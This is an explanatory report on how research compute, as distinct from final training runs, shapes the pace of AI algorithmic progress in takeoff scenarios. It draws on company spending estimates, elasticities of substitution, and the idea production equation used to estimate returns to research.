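# How research compute affects the pace of AI progress in takeoff scenarios

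## What research compute is and how it can speed up AI progress

Research compute, or experiment compute, is the computing power that AI developers use for experiments and exploratory training. It excludes the computing power used for the final training run of a released model and for running that model for customers. Research compute and research labour are the two main inputs to better AI algorithms. Research labour is the thinking and coding done by people and, increasingly, by AI systems. If AI systems come to supply most of that labour, the supply of chips for testing ideas may then determine how fast AI improves.

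### Four uses for the same chips

Before an AI company begins a model's final training run, it tries out ideas at various scales, generates synthetic data (training material that models write), and trains models that it never releases. Popular accounts tend to divide AI computing into only two categories, training and inference (running a finished model to get answers). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) find this too simple on the development side. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took only about a tenth of the money spent on development compute.

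AI systems that do research also need compute to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for the compute for experiments, for running AI researchers, and for training. Serving customers is a fourth use.

| Use | Symbol | What the chips do |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | T | Train the version of a model that the company releases |
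| Experiments (research compute) | E | Test ideas, rehearse large runs, train models that stay in-house |
| Inference for AI researchers | K | Run AI systems that write code, launch experiments and read the results |
| Serving customers | none | Answer users' requests |

These categories are hard to separate in practice. When an AI agent codes and launches an experiment, writing the code uses K and running the experiment uses E. Synthetic data is generated through inference but used for training, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, gives it a separate share of compute. Reports on OpenAI's finances for 2024 listed "training" and "research" compute as different expenses, but Epoch AI could not determine how OpenAI distinguished them, so it combined the two. Epoch AI also counted "derisking runs", which prepare for a large training run, separately from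 the final run.

All four uses compete for much the same hardware, and companies can move chips between projects within days. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the company's reinforcement learning work, in which models learn by trial and reward, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent over the following week, and other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. A company therefore chooses how to split its compute between experiments and everything else, and it can change the split as soon as one use looks more valuable than another.

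### The direct and the indirect route

Compute can raise AI capabilities directly, through a larger training run. The developer uses more chips, or runs them for longer, to train a larger model or train on more data. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used roughly 100 times more training compute with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4.5 therefore did not come from a larger training run.

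Research compute can speed up AI progress indirectly, through experiments. Researchers think of a change to the model, the data or the training method. They write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs, and finally put the ideas that worked into a core training run. OpenAI describes its own research in roughly these steps and adds that a failure at any step can hold up the rest. Research compute is used to try out the changes and learn which ones work. Every later training run can use what was learned without repeating the experiments.

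The usual measure of such knowledge is algorithmic efficiency, A, defined by how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If A doubles, the compute needed halves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites innovations such as rotary embeddings, which encode each word's position in a text, and the filtering of training data. Such innovations let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips, or a higher one with the same chips. The gains add up. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the training time needed to match the text prediction of the 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

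Effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, puts the two routes on one scale. Say a developer has 3 times the chips it had for its last model, and its algorithms are 3 times as efficient. Its effective compute is 9 times as large, because with the old algorithms it would have needed 9 times the chips to get the same model. This calculation assumes that an algorithmic improvement raises efficiency by the same factor in small and large training runs. However, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which some innovations became more valuable as training compute grew, so using a single number for algorithmic efficiency is a simplification.

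Better algorithms also let the same amount of inference compute support more AI researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's model (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025), doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of researchers. The additional researchers may then find further improvements, which turns the indirect route into a loop. Whitfill and Wu cite an early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent, though a saving of that size speeds up the loop very little.

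### Takeoff and the compute bottleneck

Takeoff is the period in which AI capabilities go from roughly human level in AI research to far beyond it. Forecasters mark its stages in different ways. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for instance, predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The length of this period matters because governments and companies would have to react within it.

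Takeoff could be fast if there is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms alone while the stock of chips stays the same. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, simulates such a case. It holds compute for experiments constant and assumes that research labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software. New ideas tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so progress accelerates only if the workforce of AI researchers grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty.

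A compute bottleneck is a state in which extra research labour adds little because there is too little compute to test its ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the sceptics' case for such a bottleneck before arguing against it. On this view, machine learning is an empirical subject, so nobody can work out from first principles which training method will work best, and past a certain point, adding brilliant programmers makes no difference if they must share the same chips. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, add that even an unlimited number of excellent researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time to finish and some discoveries have to wait for others.

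The worry has force because the two inputs, AI labour and compute, grow in different ways. A company can add AI labour by running more copies of a program or by reducing the compute each copy needs. In OpenAI's research organisation, the total running time of AI agents was below total human working time until June 2026, but by mid-August it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent's workday is worth less than a researcher's, since more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. Software improvements also help labour grow faster than hardware across the industry. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times.

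Chips, by contrast, have to be made in factories, and they need data centres and electricity to run. They also need a lot of money. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute. Money may not be the tightest constraint for the moment, though. An analysis of Anthropic's expansion, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes demand for AI chips as still outstripping supply. A stock of chips that multiplies by 2.6 in a year is growing very fast by the standards of heavy industry. But a takeoff that lasts a few months would be over before most new factories could open, so many models hold the number of chips fixed.

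### Elasticities, substitutes and complements

Arguments about the bottleneck use terms from economics such as elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay the same. If research output has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to research compute, one percent more compute brings half a percent more output. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 as compute grows, doubling compute brings about 41 percent more output.

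Cunningham and colleagues show that the elasticities in a feedback loop multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 percent better algorithms raise AI capabilities by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent higher capabilities speed up research by 0.4 percent. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms then speeds up research by only 0.2 percent. Because the elasticities multiply, one low elasticity is enough to weaken the whole loop. Elasticities can also fall over time. In a compute bottleneck, the elasticity of research output with respect to labour falls towards zero as labour grows and compute does not.

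Whether extra labour can make up for limited compute depends on whether the two are substitutes or complements. In a bakery, bakers and kneading machines are substitutes, because extra bakers can knead by hand if a machine breaks. Bakers and ovens are complements, because extra bakers can't replace a broken oven. A bakery with one oven therefore has a maximum output however many people it hires.

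The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu infer it from what companies buy. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, they must be used in fixed proportions. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. If σ is 1 or above, there is no ceiling, although each further addition of labour may achieve less than the one before.

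Skilled labour can replace some of the compute used in AI research, but not all of it. Good researchers save compute by choosing more promising ideas, designing sharper tests and stopping hopeless runs early. At some stage, though, somebody has to train a model and look at the result. Both sides of the dispute accept this. They disagree about how much compute can be saved once labour has grown a thousandfold, far beyond anything companies have experienced.

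### Two separations

Much of the disagreement between takeoff models comes from what their builders mean by "compute". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the word usually means training compute but sometimes means experimental compute, and that either could become a bottleneck. A shortage of training compute limits progress directly, because a company that discovers excellent algorithms may still have only a modest training run to use them in. A shortage of research compute limits progress indirectly, by slowing discoveries. Only a model that counts the two separately can represent a company moving chips from one use to the other.

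The other distinction is between experiments that test an isolated part at small scale and those that need an end-to-end run near the frontier. For example, an AI company can test a new data filter on a model a thousandth the size of its best. To learn whether the filter improves the finished system, the company has to train a nearly full-sized model with it and take that model through every later stage of training, which uses compute that could have gone to other work.

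Small experiments take far less compute than full-sized ones. In an example that follows Whitfill and Wu, a company has as much research compute as it uses for one frontier training run. It can run one useful experiment if only full-sized experiments are informative, but a thousand if experiments a thousandth of that size predict the outcome at full size. How often they do is an open question, and outsiders can hardly settle it because, as Ho and Whitfill note, a test at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

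When a company moves compute from research to a larger final training run, the number of experiments it can run at the scale of that final run falls faster than its research compute. For example, a company with 60 units of research compute and a final run of 10 units can run six experiments as large as its final run. If it doubles the final run to 20 units by taking 10 from research, its research compute falls by a sixth, from 60 units to 50. The number of full-sized experiments it can run falls by more than half, from 6 to 2.5, because each one now takes 20 units.

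Better algorithms do not reverse this loss. The frontier run also benefits from them, so, as Whitfill and Wu observe, the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run does not change. Forethought argues that the supposedly fixed input does grow, because doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, but this holds only for experiments whose required capability stays fixed.

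## How much AI companies spend on research compute

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their development compute between final training runs and everything else. Analysts have estimated the split from leaked accounts and stock-market filings, and the developers of one open model have measured their own split.

### Final runs against everything else

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, based on journalists' reports of documents for investors. That total includes $3 billion for training compute but excludes $1.8 billion for inference. The rest is research compute. OpenAI booked $1 billion for it in 2024 but was spreading the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion. With a three-year schedule, the R&D total would be $6 billion. All these figures are approximate because the documents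 dated from September 2024 and relied on projections for the last quarter.

Epoch AI then estimated what OpenAI had paid for the final runs of models it released or announced up to March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI estimated used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (Nvidia's flagship AI chip before 2025) for 90 to 165 days, at a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, for instance, the run would have cost about $346 million. All the final runs together cost an estimated $500 million, about a tenth of the $5 billion. The ranges are wide, but even with all three inputs at the top of their ranges, GPT-4.5's run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

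Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose comparable figures for their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared a year of each company's spending with the cost of the final training runs for the models it released, shifting the release period one quarter later. They estimated the cost of each run from the number of operations it took.

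| Developer | Period | Development compute | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Olmo 3 | Whole project | 8.34 million GPU hours | 17.8% |

The MiniMax figure is the least certain. Much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2 percent, but that is too low because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. A separate Epoch AI table of company expenses lists almost the same spending for MiniMax, $142 million, over nine months, which would also make the true share a little lower. For Z.ai, the total covers only what the company paid outside providers and leaves out its own hardware.

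The last row of the table is based on measured GPU hours for Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that 6.85 million of the whole project's 8.34 million GPU hours went to development, or 4.6 hours for every hour of a final run. They note that this falls within the range for the three companies. The comparison is inexact, because a company's R&D spending also covers research unrelated to any particular model. Still, two quite different methods both put final runs at well under a quarter of the total.

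### What the other runs are for

Some of the remaining compute goes to scaling studies, in which researchers train a series of small models of increasing size and extrapolate to a large one. Some goes to ablations, in which they leave out one ingredient and measure how much worse the model gets. Researchers also search for good training settings and compare mixtures of data, and some runs fail. A company may even complete a very large model and not release it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) mentions one such model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta trained on 32,000 H100s. This was the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, but an accounting like Denain and Wu's would count none of its compute as part of a final run.

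The Olmo 3 team also used about 4.9 million GPU hours on a separate supercomputer to generate synthetic training data. Morrison and colleagues left these hours out of the 82 percent because that supercomputer used a different kind of chip, but they estimate that the work caused slightly more carbon emissions than all the final runs combined. The non-final share overstates research compute, E, in the strict sense, because generating data is not experimenting. By 2026 this share also includes inference for AI researchers, K, since OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, according to Epoch AI.

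The share of compute spent on development, rather than on final runs, varies by training stage. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, development took 68.5 percent of Olmo 3's GPU hours. In the later stages it took more than 91 percent. The share was highest in mid-training, at 97.5 percent, because the team tried many recipes for this further round of training on selected data. Final runs in the later stages are short, so a few dozen attempts together use more compute than the final run.

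In 2025 Morrison and other co-authors reported a development share of only about 50 percent for earlier models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra stages in Olmo 3's pipeline, which went through at least six cycles of trial and error, compared with one for a pipeline with only pretraining. The extra stages can't be the whole explanation, because the 50 percent figure was for pretraining, and the development share for Olmo 3's pretraining alone was 68.5 percent. The ratio of research to training compute changes over time, which is awkward for any model that assumes a ratio, as Whitfill and Wu's does.

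### From dollars to operations

Most of these figures are in dollars, but an experiment needs operations. Denain and Wu's conversion between the two, turned round so that it starts from the money, is:

operations = (dollars ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for most training. Utilisation tends to be lower in experiments than in final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs, after crashes, and while somebody looks for a bug. In reinforcement learning, chips also sit idle when nothing has gone wrong. In Olmo 3's runs, the chips that updated the model spent about three quarters of the time waiting for other chips to finish generating answers.

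If OpenAI's $5 billion for 2024 all went on H100s at $2 an hour, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, the $500 million for final runs would have paid for 250 million chip-hours. At 35 percent utilisation, that is about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. The other $4.5 billion would have paid for 2.25 billion chip-hours. At the same utilisation, experiments would have used 2.8 × 10^27 operations, nine times as many as the final runs. At 15 percent, they would have used 1.2 × 10^27, less than four times as many as the final runs.

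Final runs could account for 10 percent of the dollars and about 21 percent of the operations. For their share of operations to reach half, experiments would have to run at a ninth of the efficiency of final runs, or about 4 percent utilisation, which seems very low for a whole company. The lower total for experiments, 1.2 × 10^27 operations, would cover two or three runs the size of Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26. OpenAI's research budget was therefore large, but too small for many tests at the scale of the biggest models that followed in 2025.

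Changing prices make spending even harder to compare between years. Analysts count capacity in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed relative to an H100. A one-year rental of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, and by August 2025 long contracts for newer chips worked out at $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that prices per GPU-hour rose by about 30 percent in 2026, and some deals look far more expensive. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is around $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, compared with probably less than $1 for the chips Google designs itself.

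Growth in spending can understate growth in computing power in one year and overstate it in the next. OpenAI's spending on compute rose 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, while its computing capacity rose about 4.5-fold from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025.

### Budgets and their growth

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
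| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

These Epoch AI estimates are in millions of H100-equivalents and cover all uses, including customers' requests. The estimates for OpenAI are among the most certain, because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres. The estimates for Google and Meta depend on a guess about how much of the parent company's hardware the AI lab gets.

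Spending on research compute has grown more slowly than these totals, at least at OpenAI. R&D took nearly three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but only about half in 2025, or roughly $8 billion. Most of the additional money went to serving customers. If R&D's share of chips matched its share of spending, its capacity roughly tripled during 2025, to some 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If R&D still gets half, it will receive about $25 billion, five times as much as in 2024.

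Anthropic's spending is growing about 4 times a year, compared with 3 times for OpenAI. It rose from $433 million in 2023 to $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Of the 2025 total, $4.1 billion was for R&D.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Forlini gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter alone. For the third quarter, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts revenue at $16.8 billion. The research firm Sacra says that was 1.72 times the compute and infrastructure expense, which makes the expense about $9.8 billion. Anthropic blamed its thinner margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, so part of the increase in expense reflects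 higher prices.

This expense line combines research compute with the compute used to serve customers, so it gives only an upper limit on research compute spending. If R&D still made up 60 percent of the total, as in 2025, Anthropic spent nearly $6 billion on R&D compute in the third quarter, more than in all of the previous year. But that share has probably fallen, given how fast Anthropic's sales have grown and what happened at OpenAI.

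Google's spending on research compute is harder to estimate. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports a line called "Alphabet-level activities", which consists mostly of shared AI research and rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025. Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of that is compute.

These companies usually spend more on R&D compute than on staff. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on all staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs except inference. OpenAI is the exception. Its R&D expenses were $19 billion in 2025, so it spent about $11 billion on staff, data and other items, more than it spent on R&D compute.

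Chip production could limit how long these budgets keep growing at this rate. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, roughly three times the stock of a year earlier. Perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, since chips take time to install. According to Epoch AI, new capacity per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the supply, though they held only 15 to 20 percent of it at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. They would hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, their total compute could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips, though they could increase research compute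 faster by moving chips from serving customers to research.

### Leaders and followers

A company at the frontier must find out for itself which ideas work. Its followers can read its papers, listen to rumours, study how its models behave and train on their output. Just knowing that something is possible saves a follower some dead ends. Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore put a larger share of development compute into final training runs, and that a competitor who knew what worked could copy a frontier model for a fraction of its full cost.

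The data only partly fit this. MiniMax devoted the highest share to final runs, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai was also behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Olmo 3 was behind too, and its team had a far smaller budget than any of the big laboratories but still used more than four fifths of its GPU hours on development.

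By contrast, experiments took only about a fifth of the electricity used to develop Noor, an older Arabic model. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* reports 10.7 megawatt-hours for early research and development and 41.6 for the main training of four models. Noor's developers were following a known recipe, but it was also much simpler than Olmo 3's, and they expected experiments to take more resources as models got larger. The share of electricity used for experiments may depend as much on the number of training stages as on the distance from the frontier, but there are too few cases to separate the two effects.

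If the argument about followers is right, it matters for takeoff mainly because of how it affects the leader. A company whose AI systems have put it well ahead of everyone else has nobody to copy, so it must pay for all its experiments itself.

Public accounts don't include the sizes of those experiments. OpenAI's $4.5 billion could have paid for nine experiments that each cost as much as all its final training runs of 2024 combined, or for 4,500 experiments at $1 million each. A company running the large experiments would need many more chips to speed up its research, while one running the small experiments might speed up a lot with better ideas about what to test.

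## The equation that links research effort to better algorithms

Most takeoff models use an equation that economists first wrote to explain growth in whole economies. The models use it to estimate how much faster a company's algorithms would improve if it bought more chips or hired more people, which the company can't work out from spending figures alone.

### Building the equation

Jones (1995) proposed the original equation in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* because earlier growth models did not fit the record of industrialised countries. Those models predicted that doubling a country's researchers would permanently double its rate of technological progress. Jones let progress become harder as technology advances, so that steady growth needs a research workforce that keeps growing.

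Applied to AI, the simplest version has each unit of research effort, F, adding the same amount to algorithmic efficiency, A, every year:

dA/dt = θ·F

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The full equation, which Whitfill and Wu apply to AI companies, adds two exponents and makes effort depend on research compute, E, and research labour, L:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(E,L)^λ

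The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 1, as in the older growth models, a given effort always brings the same percentage improvement. If φ is below 1, the percentage shrinks as algorithms get better, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. For example, if φ is 0.5 and algorithms have become 100 times as efficient as at the start, the same effort adds 10 times as much to A each year, but A is 100 times as large, so its growth rate is a tenth of what it was. If φ is above 1, progress would accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

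The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. Two teams working at the same time may test the same idea, or one may spend months on a method that the other is about to make obsolete. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

F combines compute and labour into one quantity. Modellers usually assume that doubling both inputs doubles F. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this assumption costs nothing, because F has no natural unit and λ can absorb any loss from working at a larger scale. A common starting point is the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1:

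F = E^ε·L^(1−ε)

The exponent ε is the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, and 1 − ε is its elasticity with respect to labour.

AI researchers enter the equation through L. In Whitfill and Wu's model, L is the number of human researchers plus A·K/c, where K is the inference compute used to run AI researchers and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher at the starting level of efficiency.

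### The return to research

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A = θ·A^(φ−1)·F^λ. Each extra percent of effort raises this growth rate by λ percent, and each extra percent of efficiency lowers it by 1 − φ percent. If effort grows at the rate g_F, the growth rate of A therefore changes, in proportional terms, by

λ·g_F − (1 − φ)·g_A

When progress is steady, g_A stays the same from year to year, so this expression is zero. Rearranging it gives the return to research, r:

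r = λ/(1 − φ) = g_A/g_F

If r is 2, A doubles twice each time effort doubles. If r is 0.5, A doubles once for every two doublings of effort.

Suppose AI systems do the research, and doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles research effort, F. Replacing F with A in the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). The growth rate then rises with A if φ + λ is above 1, which for any φ below 1 is equivalent to r being above 1. If r is below 1, AI still helps with research, but each doubling of A takes longer than the last.

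Progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, but the acceleration can be slow. Its speed depends on the individual values of λ and φ, not only on r. With λ at 0.6 and φ at 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the previous one. If the first doubling takes a year, the whole infinite series takes about 15 years, though real algorithms would reach some limit long before the end of the series. With λ at 0.3 and φ at 0.75, r is again 1.2, but the series takes 29 years. With λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, r is 2, and the series takes less than three and a half years.

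The one-for-one assumption is also strong. Ho and Whitfill note that it holds exactly if A measures how efficiently a company can run AI systems. If A measures how efficiently it can train them, the assumption holds only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training compute. Cunningham and colleagues test something close to this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that, with r at 1, progress would accelerate if each additional ECI point raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive by the spring of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that figure, but even if it is accurate, it amounts to only about 9 percent per point since early 2025. By this measure, research effort has risen by a little under 0.6 percent for each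 1 percent increase in A, though that figure is probably growing.

### What spending says about elasticities

Nobody outside the companies can observe ε directly, so analysts infer it from budgets. Suppose a company spends $200 million on research compute and $100 million on researchers. One percent more compute costs $2 million, and one percent more labour costs $1 million. If the company has chosen its budget well, the last dollar spent on compute buys as much research as the last dollar spent on researchers, since otherwise the company would move money from one to the other. The extra compute must therefore raise effort twice as much as the extra labour. Because doubling both inputs doubles F, the two elasticities add up to 1, so they are two thirds for compute and one third for labour, which are also the inputs' shares of spending.

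The argument fails if the company misjudges what its inputs are worth, because the shares then show only what the company believes, as Cunningham and colleagues put it. It also fails if the company cannot buy as much as it wants. When chips are in short supply, the last dollar spent on compute may produce more research than the last dollar spent on salaries, so the compute share understates the elasticity. A shortage of good researchers has the opposite effect. High chip prices alone do not invalidate the argument. Whitfill and Wu note that the market for AI chips is not competitive, because Nvidia dominates it, but a company can still compare the value of spending its last dollar on chips at Nvidia's prices with the value of spending it on salaries.

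The worst limitation for takeoff scenarios is that a spending share describes one moment. Ho and Whitfill call their share a single snapshot, and unless σ is 1, it would become outdated as AI labour grew faster than compute.

### A calculation from OpenAI's growth

Ho and Whitfill estimate r from OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. They express growth in natural-log units, so 1.1 a year means growing by a factor of about 3. OpenAI's spending on compute grew at 1.3 a year (a factor of 3.7) and its staff at 0.85 (a factor of 2.3). They use a growth rate of 1.1 for A, based on estimates of how quickly language models have come to need less training compute for the same performance.

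They take the compute share from OpenAI's 2024 budget. Setting $1 billion for research compute against $700 million for salaries gives 59 percent. Counting only research staff, adding their pay in shares and using a broader measure of R&D raises it to about 75 percent. Their central value is two thirds, so research effort grew at

2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

and r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.96. That is almost exactly at the threshold, but it describes a world in which compute and labour both grow. In a software intelligence explosion, only labour would rise with A. With the Cobb-Douglas form, doubling A then raises effort by only 26 percent, and the effective return is (1 − ε)·r, or about 0.32.

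The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time. The growth rates of 2.5 and 10 times a year for A are among the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Assumptions | r | Return if only labour grows |
|---|---|---|
| Compute share two thirds, A grows 3 times a year | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Compute share 59% | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Compute share 75% | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| A grows 2.5 times a year | 0.80 | 0.27 |
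| A grows 10 times a year | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The compute share hardly affects r, because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates, but it matters a lot once compute stops growing. The share could be even higher. By Epoch AI's wider count, OpenAI spent $4.5 billion in 2024 on compute outside final training runs. With the same $700 million for salaries, which excludes stock compensation, the compute share would be 87 percent and the return with fixed compute would be 0.12.

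The return with fixed compute stays below 1 in all of these cases. With a compute share of two thirds, r would have to exceed 3. This result depends on σ being 1, and it would change a great deal if labour could replace compute more or less easily.

Progress can also speed up temporarily when the return is below 1. If AI multiplied research labour by a thousand overnight while compute stayed the same, effort would rise tenfold, and with λ at 0.5 algorithms would at first improve about three times as fast. The speed-up would then fade as ideas became harder to find.

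Cunningham and colleagues' own calculation in September 2026 put r at about 1, with A and research effort both tripling every year. This is only weak confirmation because it relies on much the same kind of data. It also leaves out the recent surge in inference for AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Effort may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, and it is hard to tell from outside whether A's growth has sped up to match.

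### Estimates from other kinds of software

The crudest way to estimate r is to divide one growth rate by another. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this method with others that fit the whole equation and allow for random variation in progress.

| Field | Simple ratio of growth rates | Fitted r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
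| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true.

Chess has by far the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other. Erdil and colleagues' data start in 2013 and consist of daily counts of completed tests and 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength, which they converted into savings in computing time. The number of tests grew 23 percent a year and efficiency grew 55 percent, so the simple ratio of efficiency growth to test growth is 2.4. The fitted r is only about a third of that, because growth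 was not steady enough for the simple ratio to be accurate. Efficiency jumped in 2020, for instance, when Stockfish began to judge positions with a small neural network.

The chess estimate is especially relevant to research compute because its input is the number of experiments, while the estimates for the other four fields use the number of authors publishing on the subject. The fitted λ is 0.39, so doubling the number of tests made progress about 31 percent faster. But a chess test takes very little compute compared with training a language model. We also cannot tell from the data what would have happened if Stockfish had gained many more programmers and no more tests.

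For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress. They combined it with deliberately vague starting assumptions, under which r could be anywhere from 0.03 to 37.5. That one observation narrowed the range a great deal, but it isn't enough to test whether the equation fits the field. Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1.

Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models, using the number of published papers as the input. Their central estimate of the returns was above 1 and higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning. They calculate that if two thirds of the effort comes from compute that can't grow, the central estimates for all three fields shrink by a factor of three and fall below 1. The top of Erdil and colleagues' range for reinforcement learning would still be about 1.2.

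### Why past data settle so little

The OpenAI calculation uses the same shortcut that gave an estimate off by a factor of three in chess, so an r of 0.96 could easily be wrong by enough to matter. Better statistics would be of limited help, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have mostly risen together. When both grow steadily, only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ can be estimated from the data. A λ of 0.48 with a φ of 0.5 fits such a history exactly as well as a λ of 0.96 with a φ of 0. But a takeoff would begin with a sudden break from steady growth, when the difference between these cases would matter. If effort suddenly rose tenfold, progress would speed up 3 times in the first case and 9 times in the second.

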